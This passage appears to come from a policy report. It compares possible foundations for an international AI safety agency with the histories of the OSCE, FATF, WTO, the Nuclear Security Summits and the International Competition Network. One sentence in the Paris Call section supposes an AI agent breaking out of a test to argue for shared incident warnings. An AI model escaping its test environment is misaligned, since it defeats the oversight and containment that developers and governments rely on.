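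The institutions' memberships overlap more than talk of rival blocs suggests. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya all signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley. Any of these governments could propose a working group on advanced AI in Shanghai, and Kenyan officials could bring the Network's testing manual, which is public.

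### Two calls in November

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing of models "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

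An agency could build on the Paris Call because it deals with the right subject and includes companies that the agency would have to oversee. American developers can evidently sign an international safety text even when their government does not. Sharing warnings would also give a small staff useful work from the start. If an agent built on one company's model broke out of a test, other developers and governments could check their own systems for the same fault.

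But the signatories set no common risk limits and no deadlines, although a deadline had prompted companies to act after Seoul. Without a deadline, a company can say for years that outside testing is not yet appropriate.

Two weeks later in Barbados, Guterres made a more ambitious proposal for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. It is closer to a central agency than anything the summits have proposed, and the timing is convenient because the UN Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the British presidency of the G20 all fall in 2027. But Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and the proposal has no force unless governments or the next Secretary-General take it up.

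### Comparing the possible starting points

| | Charter | Secretariat | Own budget | Decision rules | Defined membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | None | None; each host uses its own officials | None; the host and sponsors pay | None; governments choose whether to sign | None; the host invites |
| The Network | A mission statement | None; the UK coordinates | None | None published; apparently consensus | Ten members |
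| UN Global Dialogue | A General Assembly resolution, with one session left | UN staff | None | The General Assembly sets its terms | All 193 UN members |
| UN scientific panel | The same resolution, for three years | UN staff | None | Works under two co-chairs; makes no policy recommendations | 40 experts |
| WAICO | An agreement signed in July 2026, which China has ratified | In the agreement; leadership unsettled in August 2026 | No figure announced | The Council decides and elects its chair | 38 founding members; open to any state |
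| Paris Call | A voluntary text | None known | None known | None known | Six countries and ten companies |
| Guterres's framework | Not yet negotiated | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Meant to be global |

WAICO now has the most developed formal structure of any candidate, although Guey and colleagues gave it only one point out of five in June, before the signing. It is also among the least focused on the dangers of advanced AI. The Network has the most experience of testing models but hardly any formal structure. The UN has the widest membership and an existing staff to draw on, but its members have given its AI bodies little time and no power. No candidate combines a developed organisation, a focus on the dangers of advanced AI and the participation of the two countries that matter most.

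If the aim is an agency that includes both the United States and China, the UN is more likely to found it than the summits or the Network. China already favours a framework centred on the UN, and both countries could join without entering a body that the other had built. Washington would have to change its policy, and the two governments would probably need to reach a smaller agreement first. The summits could help bring that about before a UN decision, since they are one of the few places where both countries have signed a text on catastrophic risk.

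An agency without the United States could start sooner. The 21 countries and the European Commission behind the September call for mandatory testing could found one themselves. It could not enter American data centres, but its members could require companies to let it test their advanced AI models before selling them in those countries. American developers would then have to choose between accepting the tests and giving up a large market. The agency could therefore reach beyond the 25% of computing power outside the United States.

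The plan depends on the members holding together. A group that included the EU would be harder to pressure than Britain alone, but the American government could still threaten to withhold chips or models, and some of the 21 might then choose an exemption over an agency. The members could announce their decision at the Geneva summit, but they would need to settle most of it beforehand because the host expects a much larger crowd and has chosen a different theme.

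## Conferences and networks that became organisations, and some that did not

No existing body combines a developed organisation with a focus on the dangers of advanced AI, so governments that want a central agency would have to either create one or build up an existing body. International bodies have grown from very little before. A series of Cold War conferences became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a temporary task force on money laundering became permanent, and a provisional trade agreement led to the World Trade Organization (WTO). But the Nuclear Security Summits ended after six years, and the International Competition Network still has no permanent secretariat after twenty-five years.

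### Fifteen years of meetings before the first office

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) opened in Helsinki on 3 July 1973 with 35 states from both sides of the Cold War. They signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Act contained commitments on security, economic cooperation and human rights, but was not a treaty. Sapiro (1995), in *Changing the CSCE into the OSCE*, quotes President Gerald Ford telling Americans before the signing that the Act would not legally bind any state. Sapiro adds that legally binding texts might have taken longer to agree and achieved less.

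The CSCE had no staff or offices at first, but it had a fixed list of participants, consensus rules and a plan to meet again. The Soviet Union wanted a permanent body. Western governments avoided this by agreeing to regular follow-up meetings, which could later consider whether one was appropriate, according to CVCE, a research centre on European history. Governments could also use these meetings to check whether others had kept their commitments. The meetings were far longer than an AI summit. The one in Madrid ran from November 1980 to September 1983.

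On 21 November 1990, a year after the Berlin Wall fell, leaders signed the Charter of Paris, which created a secretariat in Prague, a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and an Office for Free Elections in Warsaw. This ended what Moser and Peters, in *The Legal Framework of the OSCE*, call the CSCE's "nomadic mode of functioning". Under the charter, governments would lend the offices three directors and six officers in all, and would pay the people they lent. The directors would hire support staff, and the host countries would provide the premises. All the members would share the running costs, from 9.1% each for the six largest contributors to 0.2% for the smallest. The Helsinki Commission, an American government body that follows the organisation, described the offices as "minimally funded and staffed".

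The staff in Prague organised meetings, kept an archive and circulated documents, which is roughly what a secretariat for the AI summits would do first. The Vienna centre had the more demanding job of helping governments exchange military information every year and explain unusual military activities. Governments had agreed to do both before they hired anyone to help.

Foreign ministers then created the post of Secretary General in December 1992, and Wilhelm Höynck took office the following June, according to the OSCE's *First Secretary General appointed*. The organisation took its present name on 1 January 1995. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because governments wrote in the CSCE's *Budapest Document 1994* (1994) that the new name altered neither their commitments nor the body's status. In 1999 they were still discussing whether to give it legal personality, the capacity to act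 in law in its own name, according to the OSCE's *Status under international law*.

The OSCE attributes the faster institution-building to the disintegration of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. This explains the additions after 1991, but the end of the Cold War better explains the offices of 1990. Both countries helped found those offices, and Yugoslavia was to chair the first meetings of two new committees.

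The CSCE gave its new offices all three things that a forum can give an organisation. Its leaders decided at a summit to create the offices, which adopted the CSCE's rules of procedure. Staff from the arms control talks in Vienna serviced the first committee meetings until the offices had their own staff.

### A task force with an expiry date

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a short paragraph in the economic declaration of a G7 summit in Paris on 16 July 1989. Leaders asked it to assess what governments had done to stop criminals from laundering money through banks. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012–2020)*, a scholarly note on its legal basis, says that it has no founding treaty and that its secretariat is at OECD headquarters. Its members kept it going for five fixed terms, beginning in 1989, 1994, 1999, 2004 and 2012.

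The task force took these expiry dates seriously. Before the 2004 renewal, its secretariat announced that it would "only continue to exist if its member governments agree that it is necessary", according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Under Review* (2004). The 33 members then extended it to December 2012, the longest term it had received. The Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) says they did so partly because they had added terrorist financing to its work in 2001. On 12 April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended because they regarded money laundering and terrorist financing as lasting threats, according to the FATF (2019).

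By then, the task force had long been doing much of what a central agency does. It sets standards and evaluates how well countries meet them. In its thirtieth-anniversary history, the FATF (2019) credits these evaluations with getting national authorities to cooperate against crime. Organisations tend to judge their own records kindly, but the evaluations show that a body can set rules and check compliance without a treaty.

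The fixed terms probably made the task force easier to accept. A government that would have refused to create a permanent organisation in 1989 could agree to five years, and at each renewal the members could add or remove tasks. But ministers may lose interest between renewals. A ministerial speech published by the FATF proposed that ministers meet every four years to keep up their commitment.

The United States held the presidency of the Financial Action Task Force when it became permanent, during Donald Trump's first term. An administration that distrusts international organisations can therefore support one that deals with a threat it cares about. But money laundering had been a crime under American law since 1986, so the task force was mostly asking other countries to adopt controls that American banks already knew. An AI agency would ask American developers to accept tests that their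 government has left voluntary.

The G7 summit gave the task force its founding authority but had no staff to transfer to it, and the task force had to work out its own methods of evaluation. A summit with no staff of its own can seed an organisation if the leaders agree on a task and on who will house the organisation's staff.

China joined the task force in 2007 although the secretariat was at the OECD, to which China does not belong. Velasco and colleagues worried that China might not trust a summit secretariat there, but hosting a secretariat at the OECD need not keep China out, at least when China wants a say in the standards.

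### A trade treaty with a borrowed secretariat

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was supposed to be part of a larger plan for an International Trade Organization. At a conference in Havana in March 1948, 53 of the 57 governments present signed the organisation's charter. Hollman and Kovacic (2011) explain in *The International Competition Network* that most signatories then waited for the United States to ratify it, because they thought the organisation would be an empty shell without American participation. President Harry Truman sent the charter to Congress in April 1949, but Congress never approved it.

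Some of the governments preparing the charter negotiated tariffs among themselves without waiting for it, and GATT entered into force on 1 January 1948 with 23 parties, according to the United Nations' *The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization*. The Havana conference set up the Interim Commission to prepare for the organisation's first session, but the commission became GATT's secretariat instead.

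In 1959 the UN's yearbook still listed the International Trade Organization as "Not yet established". The entry, *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, mentions that GATT's members had decided to create a different organisation to administer their agreement. That organisation never opened either. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, GATT remained provisional for 47 years, until the WTO replaced it on 1 January 1995. By then negotiators had extended the trade rules to services and intellectual property, and wanted one organisation to cover everything.

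Of the five cases, the WTO is the clearest example of one body seeding another. The decision to create it came out of a round of GATT negotiations. Under its founding agreement, GATT's secretariat became the WTO's as far as practicable, and members were to be guided by GATT's customary practices.

GATT is a poor example of growth from a small beginning. It lacked a permanent organisation, but its parties had binding obligations to one another from the first day. Neither the AI summits nor the Network has similar obligations to pass on.

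Without approval from the US Congress, governments could not create the International Trade Organization they had designed in Havana. They could still cooperate under the narrower General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, but the United States had joined that agreement.

### Summits that closed on purpose

The Nuclear Security Summits aimed to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. President Barack Obama hosted the first in Washington in 2010, and leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. They issued joint communiqués, and individual governments made their own pledges. Groups of countries could also make further pledges jointly, which diplomats called gift baskets.

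The nuclear security summits were never meant to be permanent. Fifty-two countries and four international organisations attended the last one, where leaders ended the process "in this format", according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016). They adopted action plans for five existing bodies and initiatives, among them the UN, INTERPOL and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments were to carry out the plans voluntarily.

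Observers had speculated for years about whether the IAEA would take over the work of the nuclear security summits. *Nuclear Security Summit and IAEA*, an assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that leaders praised the agency in 2016 but gave it "no new powers or authorities". It also finds the IAEA action plan heavy on advocacy. Handing tasks to an existing agency therefore does not necessarily make it stronger.

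The main new institution was a Nuclear Security Contact Group. According to World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series*, senior officials were to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, assess whether governments were keeping the promises they had made at the summits, and perhaps recommend another summit. The founding statement issued by the White House (2016) lists 39 governments, including China and India but not Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns* gives only 29, which may reflect an earlier list.

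The nuclear security summits left behind a list of promises and a group of officials to follow them up, but they did not lead to an agency. They did not clearly fail, since many countries improved their protection against theft and sabotage. The AI summits have so far set up no equivalent of the Contact Group. If Geneva turned out to be the last AI summit, nobody would be responsible for following up the promises made in Seoul.

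### A network that chose to remain one

The members of the International Competition Network (ICN) are the national authorities that fight cartels and review mergers. According to the network's *What is the ICN?*, an American advisory committee called for something like it in February 2000, and officials from 14 jurisdictions launched it in New York on 25 October 2001. In the founding memorandum, posted online by the International Competition Network (2019), they said the network would not make rules and that they did not plan a permanent secretariat "for the time being". The host of each annual conference would pay for it, and the previous and next hosts would help plan it so that unfinished work carried over. The founders proposed hosts up to 2006.

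The founders of the International Competition Network (ICN) avoided creating a secretariat because they believed that one "inevitably drives the agenda", according to Competition Policy International's *Designing The ICN*, an account of the founding. Kovacic, a former American competition official, recalls that many members were determined not to copy the OECD, which had some 2,500 staff. Canada's Competition Bureau nevertheless became the de facto secretariat, as the first chair recalled in a piece published by the ICN (2021).

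The International Competition Network (ICN) had 114 members by 2010, covering nearly every jurisdiction with a competition law except China. Hollman and Kovacic compare the members to shareholders, because each agency decides every year how much staff time to invest in the network. Once senior officials stop coming, the quality of the work declines. New networks need visible results early, because agencies can turn to established bodies instead. The OECD and the UN's trade and development body both worked on competition, and some of their officials urged agencies to stay out of the ICN.

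Hollman and Kovacic also describe how a network might lead to binding rules. Countries try different approaches, the network identifies the best ones, and countries adopt these voluntarily. If enough countries are satisfied with an approach, they may write it into a treaty. This is quite close to Belfield's second and third phases, in which the AI institutes agree on procedures and governments turn them into common safeguards.

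So far, competition authorities have gone no further than voluntary adoption. The International Competition Network's *Operational Framework*, which members adopted on 9 May 2025, again states that the network's work is non-binding and that it makes no rules. Hollman and Kovacic noted in 2011 that it was often unclear how far members followed the network's recommendations, something a treaty would have required members to find out.

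The administration has grown, though. New members apply by letter to a steering group of up to about twenty agencies. The group decides by consensus, defined as almost everyone supporting a proposal or abstaining, so one member cannot block a decision. Member agencies run the secretariat for two-year terms that the group can renew. The Italian authority recently took over as the anchor of a team drawn from several agencies, according to the International Competition Network's *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025).

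The Bundeskartellamt's *ICN Annual Conference in Edinburgh (#ICN25) from 7 to 9 May 2025* (2025) reports that Andreas Mundt called the International Competition Network a "stable, mature" international organisation when he stepped down as chair in 2025. He had a point, since the network now has written rules, a defined membership and people who keep its records. But none of this has brought it closer to enforcing anything, which shows that a network can acquire many features of an organisation without becoming an agency.

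Formal organisations can also encourage the growth of networks. *In the absence of global antitrust law* credits GATT and the WTO with stimulating interest in arrangements such as the ICN, although their own work on competition was short-lived. Governments may settle for a network because they cannot agree on a treaty, without necessarily preparing for one.

### What the bodies that grew had in common

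| | CSCE | FATF | GATT | Nuclear Security Summits | ICN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery at the start | 35 participants, consensus rules, follow-up meetings | A paragraph in a G7 declaration; a home at the OECD | A treaty, 23 parties, a borrowed secretariat | Hosts' staff | A memorandum, 14 founding jurisdictions, a steering group |
| Main additions | Three offices in 1990, a Secretary General in 1993 | Terrorist financing in 2001, an open-ended mandate in 2019 | The WTO in 1995 | The Contact Group in 2016 | Fuller rules and a shared secretariat, most recently revised in 2025 |
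| What prompted them | The end of the Cold War | Terrorism, then a view that the threats would last | Wider trade rules | The planned end of the series | More members and more work |
| Time taken | 15 years from the Final Act to the first offices | 30 years to become permanent | 47 years | Closed after 6 years | No agency after 25 years |
| Passed on to an organisation | Staff, methods, founding decision | Founding decision, from the G7 | Staff, methods, founding decision | Tasks only, to existing bodies | Nothing yet |

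Age does not explain the difference. The ICN is already ten years older than the CSCE was when it opened its first offices.

Shared commitments explain more about which of these became organisations. Members of the CSCE, the FATF and GATT all accepted the same obligations or standards, whether or not these were legally binding, and had ways to check whether the others kept them. At the nuclear summits, governments chose much of what they promised, and members of the ICN decide for themselves whether to follow its recommendations. When rivals have promised the same thing, each wants to know whether the others are cheating and none wants to rely on a rival's word, so there is work for a common staff to do.

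This supports Belfield's argument that common rules lead governments to want someone to check compliance. It also suggests that the rules have to come before much of the organisation. A secretariat for the AI summits would have few obligations to oversee today, because governments have mostly promised to keep talking, and companies made the more exact promises in Seoul.

An existing organisation can hinder a new one or help it. Leaders at the nuclear security summits could give tasks to the IAEA, so they had little reason to found a new organisation. The OECD competed with the International Competition Network for officials' time, but it helped the Financial Action Task Force by hosting its secretariat.

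Outside events also mattered, especially for timing. The CSCE took fifteen years to open its first secretariat, which for the AI summits, counting from Bletchley, would mean 2038. Most of those years passed without much movement towards one, and then the CSCE's leaders created three offices within about a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall. A forum with little formal structure can be useful because it already exists, and its members know one another, when governments suddenly want to act. A serious AI accident might similarly lead governments to build on the summits, though they could also turn to the UN or to their own security agencies.

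The CSCE, the G7 and GATT all grew without American opposition. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the CSCE from the start, and the United States was also in the G7 and GATT. The trade organisation designed in Havana never opened, because the US Congress did not approve it.

### How much five cases can prove

The five cases show that a body can begin to grow without a treaty or a permanent staff, as the CSCE did. Regular cooperation does not always lead to an agency, and ICN members have cooperated for a quarter of a century without creating one.

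These five cases don't show how likely a thin body is to grow. Three of them grew, but the true rate is probably well below 60%, because successes are better documented. Historians write about the WTO and the OSCE because these became important, while a network that met a few times and faded away may have left few records.

The three bodies that grew all had shared commitments, American participation and a task that no other organisation was already doing. With so few cases, it is also impossible to tell whether any one of these was decisive or all three were necessary. The G7 shows that shared commitments do not always lead to a permanent organisation. Its members have met since the 1970s and made many promises together, yet it still has no permanent secretariat.

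Timing is another weakness. G7 leaders created the FATF in 1989, the CSCE got its offices in 1990 and the WTO opened in 1995, all in years when the end of the Cold War made governments unusually willing to build international institutions. American policy and the rivalry with China make 2026 a much less favourable time.

### The AI summits beside the nuclear ones

Among these cases, the AI summits most resemble the Nuclear Security Summits. Both rely on the host's officials, produce non-binding texts, and collect promises that only some participants make. The comparison favours the decline view, since it suggests that the AI summits could end with some useful promises but no agency.

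Closing the AI summits would leave a larger gap than closing the nuclear summits did in 2016. Leaders could then hand their work to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had inspected nuclear facilities for decades. The UN, the OECD and the institutes could take over parts of the AI summits' work, but no international body inspects AI developers. That gap would give governments a reason they lacked in 2016 to create something new.

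The nuclear summits kept to one danger for six years, so leaders could compare each year's promises with the last, whereas the AI summits have moved from catastrophic risk to adoption. Obama started the nuclear series and hosted its last meeting. No single government controls the AI series or could end it, and it has hosts until 2028. The AI series is therefore more likely to continue but less likely to complete the work it begins.

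The CSCE is a more hopeful comparison. Like the AI summits, it was a travelling series of meetings that brought rival powers together around a text with no legal force. But its members spent fifteen years returning to the commitments in one text, whereas governments at the AI summits write a new text each time, with different signatories. The Swiss hosts could use the CSCE's method without founding an organisation, by returning to the Bletchley declaration in Geneva and asking each signatory what it has done since.

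Leaders at an AI summit could also copy the G7's method of 1989: a short paragraph, a narrow task, a five-year term and an existing organisation to house the staff. This would be harder than it was for the G7, because only seven governments with similar economies had to agree on that paragraph, while an AI summit now attracts about ninety countries, including the United States, whose government opposes international oversight. A smaller group could write the paragraph during the summit and invite others to join later, as the FATF's members did.

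### The Network beside the competition authorities

The ICN is the closest match for the Network. Both connect specialised public bodies, publish voluntary guidance and leave administration to their members. The ICN's record is encouraging for those who want the Network to last. It has survived since 2001, and its members still revise their guidance. In 2025, for the first time since 2009, they updated their advice on raiding companies suspected of running cartels.

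The most important difference is that competition authorities can enforce the law in their own countries, while most AI institutes cannot. If competition authorities agree on a better way to analyse mergers, each can often apply it to the next merger it reviews, and the companies have to comply. Shared guidance therefore changes less in AI, and the Network needs national laws before it can have the influence that the ICN has without any international powers.

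The ICN also grew from 14 jurisdictions to more than a hundred members within a decade, while the Network still has its original ten. Many more countries have competition authorities than AI institutes, so open membership alone would not close that gap. But the ICN has a published procedure for joining, and the Network could easily adopt a similar one.

In one respect the Network is better prepared than the ICN to contribute to an agency. An agency could directly use the methods from the Network's joint tests, while the ICN's guidance mainly helps national authorities do their own work.

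The ICN's new rules are also relevant to whether the United States would accept a small secretariat for the Network. In May 2025, during Trump's second term, ICN members adopted a secretariat shared among several agencies. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both had leading roles in the ICN that year. The White House may not have approved of the arrangement, or even noticed it. But American agencies have stayed in a network whose staff remain employees of national governments and make no rules, and the AI institutes could propose the same arrangement.
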